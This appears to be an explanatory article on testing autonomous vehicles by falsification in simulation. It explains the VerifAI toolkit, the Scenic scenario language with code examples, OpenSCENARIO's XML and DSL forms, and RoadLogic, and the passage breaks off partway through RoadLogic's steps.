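# Scenario Description Languages and Search Methods for Falsifying Autonomous Systems

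## What falsification is and how a test search runs

Falsification searches in simulation for situations in which an autonomous system breaks a stated requirement. The system may be a car, drone, aircraft or robot, and the requirement can be as simple as keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. An engineer first writes a computer-readable description of a family of situations. Software then picks situations from that family, simulates them and checks each run against the requirement. A run that breaks the requirement is a counterexample, which the engineer can replay, study and perhaps use to repair the system. Counterexamples may still exist even if the search finds none.

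### Why road miles are not enough

Severe crashes are rare per mile, so a test car seldom meets the situations that lead to them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, works out what this rarity means for a developer who wants to demonstrate safety by driving.

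In the simplest version of the calculation, a car has fatal accidents at a rate of $r$ per mile and every mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the developer needs that chance to fall to 5% at $r = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. This gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-r)$, or about 275 million miles without a death, which is the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. The formula assumes a fixed rate, so the car must also stay the same throughout. Kalra and Paddock's totals run up to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the test has to demonstrate, and they concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

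The robotaxi operator Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the RAND figure, but it drove them as a working taxi service, not as a test before release. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies that about three such crashes occurred, which is too few for engineers to learn much about what makes the car fail. The comparison is the company's own and covers only city streets. Even at this mileage, Waymo cannot yet separate out fatal crashes in its statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report of September 2026.

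In simulation, testers don't have to wait for a rare condition to occur on the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenic*, their paper on the scenario language of that name, that such a condition is no harder to test than a common one. Once someone has written the condition down, a computer can generate as many instances as the budget allows.

### Falsification, proof and failure rates

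Engineers can ask several different things of a simulated system, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, set them out in a common notation. Let $x$ stand for everything the tester can set, which they call the disturbance: starting positions, weather, or a whole sequence of actions by other road users. Let $f$ stand for the system and its surroundings running together, so that $f(x)$ is the resulting trajectory, the record of how the situation unfolded. Let $\psi$ be the set of trajectories that satisfy the specification, meaning the requirement in a form that a program can check. Falsification then looks for

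$$\text{any } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Verification means proving that $f(x) \in \psi$ for every $x$. A single counterexample shows that the system does not always meet its requirement, but a million passing runs do not prove that it does, because infinitely many points remain untried when positions and speeds vary continuously. Corso and colleagues say only that confidence grows with further sampling.

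Estimating a failure rate requires a probability $p(x)$ for every disturbance, that is, a model of how often each situation arises in the world. The failure rate is the total probability of the disturbances that end in failure. Falsification doesn't need $p$, so it takes less work, but the search may find a failure that depends on a coincidence no driver will ever encounter. Some methods fall between the two and look for the most likely failure, the counterexample with the highest $p(x)$.

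Proof also needs access to the inside of the system. Methods such as model checking work on a mathematical model of the system and, when they succeed, either find a failure or rule one out, but they are hard to scale. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Falsifiers usually avoid this difficulty by treating $f$ as a black box. They supply a disturbance and observe the resulting trajectory, assuming nothing about the code that produces it. The same search can therefore test a hand-written controller, a neural network or a closed-source commercial product. However, only the results of its own runs can guide the search.

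### Once round the loop

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) describes a toolkit of the same name from the University of California, Berkeley, whose modules match the stages of a falsification search. In one test, a simulated car has to steer around a broken-down car and traffic cones blocking the road. It follows its lane using ordinary computer vision while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate drops below 15 m, the car changes lane, then goes back to following its lane.

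The loop starts from a scenario program, a text that defines the family of situations to test. For the cone test, the group wrote it in Scenic, which describes a scene by the positions and relations of its objects. The quantities that the search may adjust make up the feature space. In this test, they were the starting positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the ego (the vehicle under test). Searching over camera images pixel by pixel would involve a far larger space, and most of its points would not depict a road.

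A sampler picks one point from the feature space. Passive samplers ignore earlier results and may draw points at random or step through a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the space. Active samplers use earlier results to choose the next point.

The simulator builds the scene from the chosen values and runs it, with the car's own software controlling the ego vehicle. The two exchange only a configuration, which VerifAI sends, and a trajectory, which the simulator returns. Dreossi and colleagues kept the interface this small so that the toolkit would work with the many simulators companies already use.

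Next, a monitor checks the trajectory against the specification. In the cone test, the car had to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. This specification described the behaviour of the whole car and did not mention the neural network, because nobody knows how to define a traffic cone's appearance in terms of pixels. The monitor can return either a pass or fail, or a robustness value, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it.

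An active sampler uses the score to choose the next point, and the loop repeats. VerifAI also records each counterexample as a row in an error table, with one column per feature, so that an engineer can look for values that recur among the failures. In the cone test, active sampling found a scene in which the broken-down car was orange. The network detected the car instead of the cones, and the ego began its lane change too early, did not complete it, and crashed.

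### Four levels of describing a scenario

Before a test search can run, someone has to turn an idea about traffic into values for a simulator. Researchers on automated driving usually distinguish four levels of description for this process. The table describes one situation, a right turn across the path of a bicycle, at each level. The functional, logical and concrete entries come from *SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for modelling scenarios, and the abstract entry states the same situation as a set of constraints.

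| Level | Form | The right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | At an intersection the ego turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. |
| Abstract | Formal constraints on what happens | The ego starts on one road and ends on the road to its right. The bicycle crosses that second road while the ego is turning. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, ego speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bicycle speed 0.8–1.2 m/s. |
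| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Lane width 3.0 m, ego speed 1.3 m/s, bicycle speed 1.0 m/s. |

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, introduced the functional, logical and concrete levels. They found that the stages of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, place contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts who assess hazards need sentences they can discuss, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a test bench needs exact values that it can reproduce. They allow the ranges in a logical scenario to have probability distributions and to be linked by conditions, for example that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes. They note that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only once someone adds the system's expected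 behaviour.

The abstract level dates from 2021, and its boundary with the logical level caused some confusion. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) try to clear this up with mathematical definitions. They define a logical scenario as a function that maps each point in a parameter space to a concrete scenario, and an abstract scenario as a temporal logic formula that admits every concrete scenario satisfying it. Drawing a member of a logical scenario therefore only requires picking numbers from ranges, while finding a member of an abstract one can require a constraint solver. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present RoadLogic, a framework for abstract scenarios. It uses a solver to find a rough plan, a motion planner to turn the plan into drivable paths, and a monitor to check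 that the finished run still fits the original description.

Scenic is hard to assign to one level. Neurohr and colleagues include it in their history of abstract, declarative languages, whereas Bartocci and colleagues call it operational because its programs state in detail how to carry out a scenario. Both descriptions have some basis, since a Scenic author builds objects one by one, as in an ordinary program, and can then add constraints that the result must satisfy.

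A concrete scenario fixes values at the start of a run, but these do not by themselves determine what happens, because the ego and the other road users still have to act. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the attribute-level concrete scenario, which exists before the run, from the trajectory that results when all the models run. A sampler chooses the scenario, and a monitor scores the trajectory.

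A logical scenario with continuous parameter ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. A grid tests only evenly spaced values of each parameter, but ten values for each of ten parameters already require ten billion runs. A grid can also miss the worst cases if they lie between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than those it simulated.

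### A right turn in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues report a complete search small enough to follow from end to end. In CARLA, an open driving simulator, they tested an agent that is an example script from the simulator's code repository. The agent obeys traffic lights, keeps to its lane and tries to avoid collisions. It has a planner, which decides what to do, and a controller, which carries out the decision, but no perception component. Nothing like the orange car could mislead it, so any failure has to come from how it chooses and times its manoeuvre.

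In their scenario program, the ego approaches an intersection to turn right. Its traffic light turns green, but a car on the crossing road runs the red light, and the ego has to choose whether to yield or turn. The crossing car reacts a little, slowing down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front of it. Three things vary from run to run.

- The trigger distance is the gap between the two cars at which the ego's light changes to green. It varies uniformly between 10 and 30 m.
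- The speed of the crossing car varies uniformly between 5 and 12 m/s.
- The place is a random four-way intersection on the map.

The program names no particular map, so the researchers could run the same code on two of CARLA's towns, Town05 and Town03.

They wrote the safety rule in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for stating what must hold and when. If $d$ is the distance between the two cars in metres, the rule is $\Box\,(d > 5)$, where the box means "at all times". Under the usual definition, the robustness value of a run is the smallest distance between the cars minus 5, so a run with a smallest distance of 3.5 m has a value of −1.5.

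VerifAI generated 2,000 scenarios for each map and scored every run. About 21% of the runs on Town05 (roughly 420) and 17% on Town03 (roughly 340) violated the rule. As the paper describes the set-up, VerifAI sampled from fixed distributions, so the scores did not influence which scenarios it tried next. Failures were common enough here that the search did not need that guidance.

A run counts as a violation as soon as the gap between the cars shrinks to five metres, whether or not they touch, so the percentages are not crash rates. Every run also contains a driver who ignores a red light, at speeds and trigger distances spread evenly over ranges the researchers chose. Other ranges would have given different percentages for the same agent.

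The trigger distance mattered most, and most violations occurred when the light changed at a distance of 15 to 25 m. The pattern was broadly the same in both towns. A plausible explanation is that an early green gives the ego time to clear the intersection first and a late green releases it when the crossing car is almost through, so the two meet when the timing is in between. The paper does not test this explanation.

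Fremont and colleagues also averaged the robustness values at each intersection and found that some intersections were much harder for the agent than others. The agent failed most often at those with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m. When the researchers tested it again at such intersections, the geometry often led both cars to merge into the same lane at the same moment, when otherwise one would have finished its manoeuvre first.

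## How a Scenic program describes a scenario

Scenic, the language used for the right-turn test, is a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over situations that a simulator can run, and each execution of the program draws one of them. Fremont and colleagues, who designed the language, point out that if software placed a dozen cars uniformly at random, many would face sideways or backward and some would overlap. About 20 lines of Scenic can instead describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, with the cars arranged differently in every draw.

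Scenic's designers created a new language, rather than a library for an existing probabilistic one, because a library could not easily offer the syntax they wanted for spatial relations and interrupts. A separate language also let them forbid constructs that slow down sampling.

The example built up below comes from Scenic's tutorials and describes a badly parked car that pulls into the road as the ego approaches. It uses Scenic 3. According to Scenic's documentation, papers from before 2023 use an older syntax, which differs most visibly in creating objects without `new`.

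### Objects and random values

Three lines are enough for a scene with two cars:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The first line loads a world model, a library that holds everything specific to one simulator, here the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the roads and cars come from this library. The second line creates a car and makes it the ego, and the third creates another car.

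Neither car has a stated position, yet both end up on a road and facing along it, because the class `Car` supplies default values. Scenic's tutorial gives a simplified definition of this class, which reads as follows in version 3 terms:

```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    parentOrientation: roadDirection at self.position
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
    width: self.model.width
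    length: self.model.length
```

Here `road` is a region, or set of points, and `new Point on road` picks one of them uniformly at random. `roadDirection` is a direction field, which gives the normal direction of traffic at every point of the road. The property `parentOrientation` is the direction from which Scenic measures an object's own rotation, so a car with no rotation faces the way the traffic flows. The `model` property holds the type of car, drawn at random from several, which determines the car's width and length. It is unrelated to the `model` statement in the first program.

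Scenic evaluates these defaults separately for each object, so the two cars get independent positions. A variable assigned with `x = Range(0, 1)`, however, stands for one random number, so the pair `(x, x)` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. `Range` gives a uniform distribution over an interval, and `Uniform` gives an equal choice among listed values. Scenic also has weighted choices and normal and truncated normal distributions, and users can define their own distributions.

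The parked car takes four more statements, which replace everything after the first line:

```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
parkedCar = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
                    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

An `OrientedPoint` has a position and a direction but no body, and it does not appear in the finished scene. `visible curb` is the part of the curb that the ego can see. The curb has its own direction field, so `spot` is a random visible point that faces along the curb. `badAngle` is a turn of 10 to 20 degrees to either side with equal probability. The last statement puts the car half a metre to the left of `spot`, away from the curb, and turns it by `badAngle` from the direction of traffic. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.

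### How Scenic combines specifiers

Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing ...` are specifiers. They exist because people describe locations in many ways that sound alike but mean different things. For example, "3 m left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi" are different places if the taxi stands at an angle to its lane. A location can also depend on the object's other properties. A car "0.5 m left of the curb" has its right side 0.5 m from the curb, but its `position` is its centre, so the software must first determine the car's width, which depends on the type of car.

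In an ordinary object-oriented language, the programmer would randomly choose a type of car, compute the position from its width, and pass both to the function that builds the car. Otherwise, the programmer would need a separate function for each combination, such as cars placed left of something or buses placed left of something. In Scenic, the programmer writes the specifiers in any order and adds `with model ...` to make the car a bus, and Scenic shifts the centre to suit the new width.

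Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* defines a specifier by the properties it sets and those it needs beforehand. Each property that it sets has a priority. Priority 1 is the highest, and no other specifier can override it. A specifier that sets a property at priority 2 or 3 only proposes a value, which a specifier with a higher priority can replace. For the parked car, these are the specifiers that matter, including the defaults from the class:

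| Specifier | Sets (priority) | Needs first |
|---|---|---|
| `left of spot by 0.5` | `position` (1), `parentOrientation` (3) | `width` |
| `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` | `yaw`, `pitch`, `roll` (1) | `position`, `parentOrientation` |
| Default width | `width` | `model` |
| Default type of car | `model` | nothing |

`yaw` is the car's rotation about the vertical axis. The other two angles measure tilt and stay at zero on a flat road. The procedure has five steps.

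1. Scenic looks for properties that two specifiers set at the same priority. The parked car has none.
2. It lists every property the car must have, including those that the car inherits from its class.
3. It fills the gaps with defaults. The width, length and type of car come from the class. The default position, a random point on the road, drops out because `left of` supplies one, and the default `parentOrientation` drops out for the same reason.
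4. It draws up a graph of which specifier needs the results of which others.
5. It sorts the graph so that every specifier comes after those it needs, then evaluates them in that order: type of car, width, position, angle.

Suppose Scenic samples a car width of 2 m and a `badAngle` of 15 degrees, at a point where the curb runs at 30 degrees. The car's centre is then 1.5 m to the left of `spot`, half the car's width plus the half-metre gap. If the road bends slightly, the direction of traffic at that centre may be 31 degrees. The car therefore faces 46 degrees, 16 degrees from the direction of the curb. Scenic must compute the position before this angle because `roadDirection` depends on position.

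`left of` accounts for the car's width but not for the turn applied afterwards, so the half-metre gap holds only for a car parallel to the curb. If the car in this example were 4.5 m long, one of its corners would stick out about 8 cm past the curb line. In Fremont and colleagues' study of car detection, cars had to lie within the road, and under that rule Scenic would discard such a sample.

An ambiguity or a cycle among specifiers stops the program. If the author added `at (120, 300)` to the parked car, Scenic would report an ambiguity because two specifiers would set `position` at priority 1. `new Car left of (10, 20), facing roadDirection` creates a cycle. Because the point (10, 20) has no direction of its own, Scenic needs the car's orientation to place its right side there, but it needs the car's position to look up the orientation. The parked car avoids this because `spot` already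 has a direction.

The `on` specifier is the one exception to the rule against setting a property twice, because it can modify a position that another specifier has set. In `new Car ahead of ego by 100, on road`, `ahead of` sets the position and `on` moves it onto the road's surface. `on` also sets `parentOrientation` at priority 2, which overrides the value that `ahead of` sets at priority 3. On a bend, the new car therefore faces along the road at its own location instead of facing the same way as the ego.

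### Requirements and mutation

Nothing in the program so far prevents the parked car from overlapping the ego. Scenic adds this condition itself: by default, objects may not intersect and must lie inside the workspace, the area that the world model allows. Before version 3, each object also had to be visible from the ego, as Scenic's list of changes records. An author can add further conditions with `require`:

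```
require (distance to parkedCar) > 20
```

This is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy. Here it ensures that the ego has some road to cover before it reaches the parked car. Formally, Scenic removes all outcomes that break the requirement and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If `x` is uniform between 0 and 1, adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

Requirements save authors from working out geometry by hand. The tutorial places a second car 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego and up to 10 m to either side, then requires that the ego lie within the second car's 30-degree cone of view, so the second car is roughly oncoming. Without `require`, the author would have to work out where on the map the ego has room for an oncoming car ahead of it, which rules out one-way roads, for example. The requirement also changes the distribution of the ego's position,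 even though the line that creates the ego places it uniformly over all roads. With several requirements, the sampled locations may therefore be distributed quite differently from what the program seems to describe.

A soft requirement, written `require[0.5] ...`, must hold with at least the stated probability. This is useful for training data, for example when at least 90% of the images should show a car on the right side of the road. *VAST* (2026), which presents a toolchain for testing the driving software Autoware, cites such built-in constraints and distributions as a reason for generating its scenes with Scenic.

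An engineer who has found a scene in which the system fails can use mutation to vary it. The engineer writes the scene with exact values, such as `taxi = new Car at (120, 300), facing 37 deg`, and adds the line `mutate taxi`. Scenic then adds normally distributed noise to the taxi's position and direction, with standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees by default. The line `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both. Scenic adds the noise after running the rest of the program and before checking the requirements, so a mutated taxi still cannot overlap another car. By varying some objects and leaving others fixed, the engineer can find out which features of the scene matter to the failure.

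### Behaviours and interrupts

For the car to pull out, the program needs objects that act over time, so its first line changes to `model scenic.domains.driving.model`. This library reads a road map in a standard format and supplies cars, pedestrians and common manoeuvres. The same program then runs in any simulator that supports the library, including CARLA.

An object acts through its behaviour, a routine that chooses actions, such as setting the throttle or the steering angle, at each time step. The parked car gets this one:

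```
behavior PullIntoRoad(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()

parkedCar = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
                    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection,
                    with behavior PullIntoRoad
```

The program gives the ego no behaviour because the software under test is assumed to drive it. A program can also script the ego's behaviour. For instance, an example program in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, specifies the ego's target speed and braking force as ranges.

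According to Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, a behaviour runs like an ordinary function until it reaches `wait`, which means no action, or `take`, which issues one or more actions. It then pauses while Scenic collects the actions of all the other objects. The simulator advances by one step, Scenic reads back the new positions and speeds, and every behaviour continues from where it stopped. In CARLA, a step lasts 0.1 s by default, according to CARLA's documentation. If the ego starts 30 m from the parked car and approaches at 10 m/s, the distance shrinks by 1 m per step, so the parked car waits for 15 steps and starts to drive when the ego is 15 m away. The statement `do` runs another behaviour until that one ends, and `FollowLaneBehavior` runs until the simulation is over.

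Scenic draws the random values inside a behaviour during the simulation, not when it generates the scene. If a line such as `threshold = Range(4, 7)` is at the top of a behaviour, Scenic draws one threshold for the whole run. If a distribution for braking strength is inside a loop, Scenic draws a new strength at every step in which the car brakes.

Interrupts add a complication to an existing behaviour without changing its code:

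```
behavior FollowAvoidingObstacles():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic checks the condition at the start of every step. While the nearest object is 5.4 m away, the car follows its lane. When the distance falls to 4.8 m, Scenic suspends lane following and the car brakes fully for one step. If the distance has grown to 5.1 m by the next step, lane following resumes where it left off. Otherwise, the car brakes again.

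A behaviour can have several interrupts, and the later ones take precedence. The tutorial's example is a car that follows its lane, overtakes when an obstacle is less than 20 m ahead, and takes evasive action when a collision is less than 5 seconds away. An evasive action can interrupt an overtaking manoeuvre, which then resumes and finishes before lane following continues. When one `try` block contains another, the outer block's interrupts take precedence. A user can therefore take this driving behaviour from a library and wrap it in a new `try` block with an interrupt that makes the car brake suddenly in one particular place.

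Resuming an interrupted behaviour is not always safe. For example, a car that swerves onto the shoulder to avoid an accident is no longer in a lane when lane following resumes. Behaviours can therefore have preconditions, which Scenic checks when the behaviour starts, and invariants, which it also checks each time the behaviour resumes. If one fails, Scenic discards the simulation unless the program handles the failure, for instance by steering the car back onto the road.

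### Monitors and composed scenarios

Requirements can also apply to a whole run. `require always` sets a condition that must hold at every step, and `require eventually` sets one that must hold at some step. Version 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. For rules that are awkward to write as formulas, an author can define a monitor, a routine that runs alongside the behaviours but controls no object. One example monitor counts the steps a given car spends in an intersection and rejects the run once the count exceeds 100.

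Unlike the monitor that scores a run in VerifAI, these monitors check whether a run belongs to the scenario, not whether it fails. Scenic discards any run that breaks a requirement and draws a new run. If a tester wrote the five-metre rule from the right-turn test as `require always (distance to otherCar) > 5`, Scenic would discard the runs the tester wanted to find.

Authors can wrap a scenario in a named block and use it to build larger ones. Here is a version of an example from Fremont and colleagues, in the syntax of version 3:

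```
scenario ParkedCar(gap=0.25):
    precondition: ego.laneGroup._shoulder != None
    setup:
        spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
        parkedCar = new Car left of spot by gap

scenario Main():
    setup:
        ego = new Car
    compose:
        do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)
```

The `setup` block creates objects, and the `compose` block specifies which smaller scenarios to run and when. `Main` runs two copies of `ParkedCar` at once, so the scene has three cars. Two `do` statements on separate lines would run one scenario after the other. The `compose` block can also use interrupts, for example to let a parked car pull out in front of a lead car once the ego comes close to it. An `override` statement can give the lead car a more cautious behaviour during this event, after which its old behaviour resumes.

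For a general drive through a city, `do choose` picks one scenario at random from those in a list whose preconditions hold at that moment. A driver who runs a red light makes sense only at an intersection, and `ParkedCar` needs a road with a shoulder. If the list contains a red-light runner, a jaywalker and a parked car, and the road has no shoulder, Scenic picks one of the first two with equal probability, provided that both can occur there.

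### A scene plus a policy

A Scenic program contains no trajectories, because the language has no model of motion. `SetThrottleAction(0.5)` moves a car by an amount that depends on its mass, its engine and the road, and all of these belong to the simulator. The ego's path also depends on software that the program does not contain. Fremont and colleagues therefore define the output of a program as a pair. The first part is a scene, which fixes every property of every object at the start together with global settings such as the weather. The second part is a policy, a function from the history of scenes so far to the actions of all objects in the next step:

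$$\pi(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t) = (a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting scene, $s_t$ the current one, and $a_i$ the actions of object $i$. The simulator supplies each new scene. At every step, Scenic computes the policy in a fixed order:

1. It runs the `compose` blocks of all active scenarios.
2. It checks the `require always` conditions.
3. It runs the monitors.
4. If any of these has signalled the end of the run, it checks that each `require eventually` condition held at some point. It then keeps the run or discards it.
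5. It runs the behaviours and collects their actions. If a behaviour signals the end, it repeats the check in step 4.

Requirements come before termination, so Scenic discards a run that would have ended in the same step in which it broke a rule.

Fremont and colleagues call the pair of scene and policy a concrete scenario. The policy can make random choices, such as the braking strength above, so two runs from the same scene may differ even in the same simulator. Since version 3, users can save a finished simulation and replay it, which lets them reproduce a counterexample.

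The definition can also be used to compare a program with traffic that no program generated. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) treat each behaviour as a function $b$ from the history of observations $i_0, \dots, i_j$ to the set of manoeuvres possible at step $j$. A recording matches the program if its first observation is a possible starting scene and every recorded manoeuvre lies in the corresponding set. In their example, the ego follows its lane towards a stationary car and changes lane once the distance falls below a random threshold between 1 and 15 m. A recording can match if the ego changes lane 12 m from the stationary car, but not if it does so at 20 m. Because the sets carry no probabilities, a rare manoeuvre matches as well as a common one. The method covers only part of the Scenic language.

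### Parameters for an outside sampler

The distributions in a Scenic program do not change from one run to the next, so on their own they cannot steer a search towards failures. An author can hand selected quantities to an outside sampler instead, as Scenic's documentation of external parameters describes. For the parked car, these might be the gap to the curb and the distance at which it pulls out:

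```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
gap = VerifaiRange(0.25, 1)
trigger = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
parkedCar = new Car left of spot by gap,
                    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection,
                    with behavior PullIntoRoad(trigger)
```

When Scenic compiles the program, it passes all the external parameters to VerifAI. Before each new scene, VerifAI chooses values for these parameters, and an active sampler also receives the score of the previous run. Scenic then treats these values as fixed and samples everything else. The `'ce'` setting in the first line selects cross-entropy sampling, which shifts probability towards values that scored low in earlier runs. Without that line, VerifAI would use a Halton sequence. The author can also supply a prior as the starting point for the search, such as a normal distribution around 15 m for `trigger`.

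The external sampler cannot control the quantities that Scenic samples itself. In this program, the position of `spot` and the size of `badAngle` still vary at random, so the same `gap` and `trigger` can lead to a crash in one run and a wide miss in the next. Making every quantity an external parameter would remove this noise but enlarge the search space.

Scenes that break a requirement never run, so they have no score of their own. Scenic's source code assigns them a score of 1 by default. The cross-entropy sampler doesn't learn from this score because it is positive. According to a comment in the code, users of other active samplers should set a suitable value themselves, because a sampler could otherwise treat an impossible scene as a safe one.

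### What the language leaves out

Outside behaviours, monitors and `compose` blocks, an `if` or a loop cannot depend on a random value. For example, a program cannot draw a random number and loop that many times to create pedestrians, or place a cyclist if a randomly chosen road has two lanes and a bus if it has four. Fremont and colleagues introduced restrictions of this kind to make sampling faster. Without random branches, the compiler can determine in advance how each quantity depends on the others and rule out parts of the sample space before drawing anything.

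The tutorial notes that users can often work around this. They can use `filter` to pick out the two-lane roads from the map and then choose one at random, or write a separate scenario for each case and let `do choose` select among them. These workarounds handle a choice between a few alternatives fairly well. A scene whose number of objects varies freely is harder, and may require several programs or a `compose` block that creates the objects while the simulation runs.

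Scenic leaves the physics to the simulator, so the same language can describe cars, aircraft and a Mars rover. But this also means that the program effectively contains an unknown function, the simulator. Fremont and colleagues note that this complicates the use of standard inference techniques for probabilistic programs, and that Scenic does not analyse behaviours in the way it analyses the starting scene. For example, Scenic generally has to simulate the drive to check whether it satisfies `require eventually ego in intersection`.

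Each discarded run takes simulator time, so a narrow requirement on events late in a run can waste most of the simulation budget. When a run broke a requirement, Scenic used to try up to 100 runs from the same starting scene by default. Version 3 tries one and then draws a new scene, because another run from the same start might well fail in the same way.

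## Other scenario languages and scenarios written from text

Scenic comes from university research, while the car industry has its own standard for test scenarios, OpenSCENARIO, which has two forms that describe traffic in very different ways. Writing scenarios in any of these languages takes skill and time, so some researchers now use language models to turn crash reports and traffic rules into scenario programs.

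### OpenSCENARIO in two forms

The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM) maintains OpenSCENARIO. ASAM (2026) lists car makers such as BMW and Volvo, suppliers such as Bosch, and makers of simulation tools among its contributors. The older form of OpenSCENARIO is an XML file format that sets out manoeuvres step by step. The newer form, first released as OpenSCENARIO 2.0 (ASAM, 2022), is a domain-specific language (DSL), a programming language for one particular purpose.

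A cut-out illustrates the difference. In this manoeuvre, the car ahead of the ego swerves into another lane and reveals a stopped car. An XML scenario is a storyboard of stories and acts, and the events within an act specify when actions happen. For the cut-out, an author might place the lead car 40 m ahead of the ego at 15 m/s and the stopped car another 150 m down the road. A single event makes the lead car move one lane to the left when it comes within 30 m of the stopped car. A simulator can execute this directly, and the author can turn any of the numbers into a parameter and vary it. However, the event doesn't depend on what the ego does. If the ego drives more slowly than the author expected, the lead car may swerve while the ego is still 100 m behind it, which makes the test easy.

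In the DSL, the author describes what the finished run should look like. This version adapts an example from a tutorial by ASAM:

```
scenario cut_out:
    lead: vehicle
    stopped: vehicle
    do serial():
        approach: parallel():
            sut.vehicle.drive()
            lead.drive() with:
                position([20m..60m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: end)
                lane(same_as: sut.vehicle, at: end)
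            stopped.drive() with:
                position([20m..60m], ahead_of: lead, at: end)
                lane(same_as: lead, at: end)
                speed(0kph, at: end)
        swerve: parallel(duration: [1s..4s]):
            sut.vehicle.drive()
            lead.drive() with:
                lane(side_of: sut.vehicle, side: left, at: end)
            stopped.drive() with:
                speed(0kph)
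```

`sut.vehicle` is the ego, the system under test. The scenario has two consecutive phases, and all three cars drive in both. By the end of the first phase, the lead car has to be 20 to 60 m ahead of the ego in the same lane, with the other car at rest 20 to 60 m beyond the lead car. The program specifies no starting positions or initial speeds. The simulation tool has to bring the lead car to the required position ahead of the ego, whatever the ego does.

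ASAM's tutorial also gives the scenario a goal of at least ten cut-outs to each side. If a batch of runs contains too few to the right, the author can add a constraint in a separate file to allow only right cut-outs, without changing the original scenario.

Formally, a DSL scenario is a test that a recorded run passes or fails. Bartocci and colleagues, who built RoadLogic, write out the rules for a fragment of the language. The rule for two phases in series is

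$$(\tau, t, t') \models \varphi_1 \cdot \varphi_2 \iff \exists\, t'' \in (t, t') : (\tau, t, t'') \models \varphi_1 \text{ and } (\tau, t'', t') \models \varphi_2.$$

The run $\tau$ satisfies the series between times $t$ and $t'$ if, at some moment $t''$, the first phase ends correctly and the second begins. The scenario therefore defines a set of valid runs but, unlike a Scenic program, does not assign them probabilities. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), the DSL has no built-in distribution function for parameter values, although scenario writers can call an external one.

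Both forms are current. ASAM released DSL version 2.2.0 in March 2026. XML version 1.4.0 followed in May (ASAM, 2026). Both standards are in maintenance mode, in which ASAM collects change requests. They are not compatible with each other, and ASAM does not directly support conversion between them, according to *5 Backward compatibility*, a chapter of the DSL standard. ASAM also cautions that the same XML scenario may turn out differently in different simulators.

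Simulation tools may support only older versions of OpenSCENARIO. ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support* says that CARLA's scenario tool partially supports XML version 1.0. TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes an interpreter for version 1.2, which the company built to test the driving software Autoware. Researchers have also created open alternatives, such as the XML-based language described in WISE Lab's *GeoScenario2*, which uses OpenStreetMap for its roads.

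### From a description to a run

The DSL standard defines which runs are valid and leaves producing them to toolmakers. A tool may generate a single valid run, a representative selection, or runs that fill gaps in coverage. Foretellix, which helped write the standard, sells a tool that supports the language. Bartocci and colleagues describe RoadLogic as the first open-source tool to cover every step from a DSL scenario to a checked simulation.

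RoadLogic's running example is an overtake. Car `v1` starts 10 to 20 m behind `v2` in the same lane, moves to its left, gets 1 to 10 m ahead, and finishes 5 to 10 m ahead in the same lane as `v2`. RoadLogic handles it in five steps.

1. It translates the scenario into a symbolic automaton, a chain of states in which each transition has a condition, such as "`v1` is in a lane to the left of `v2`".
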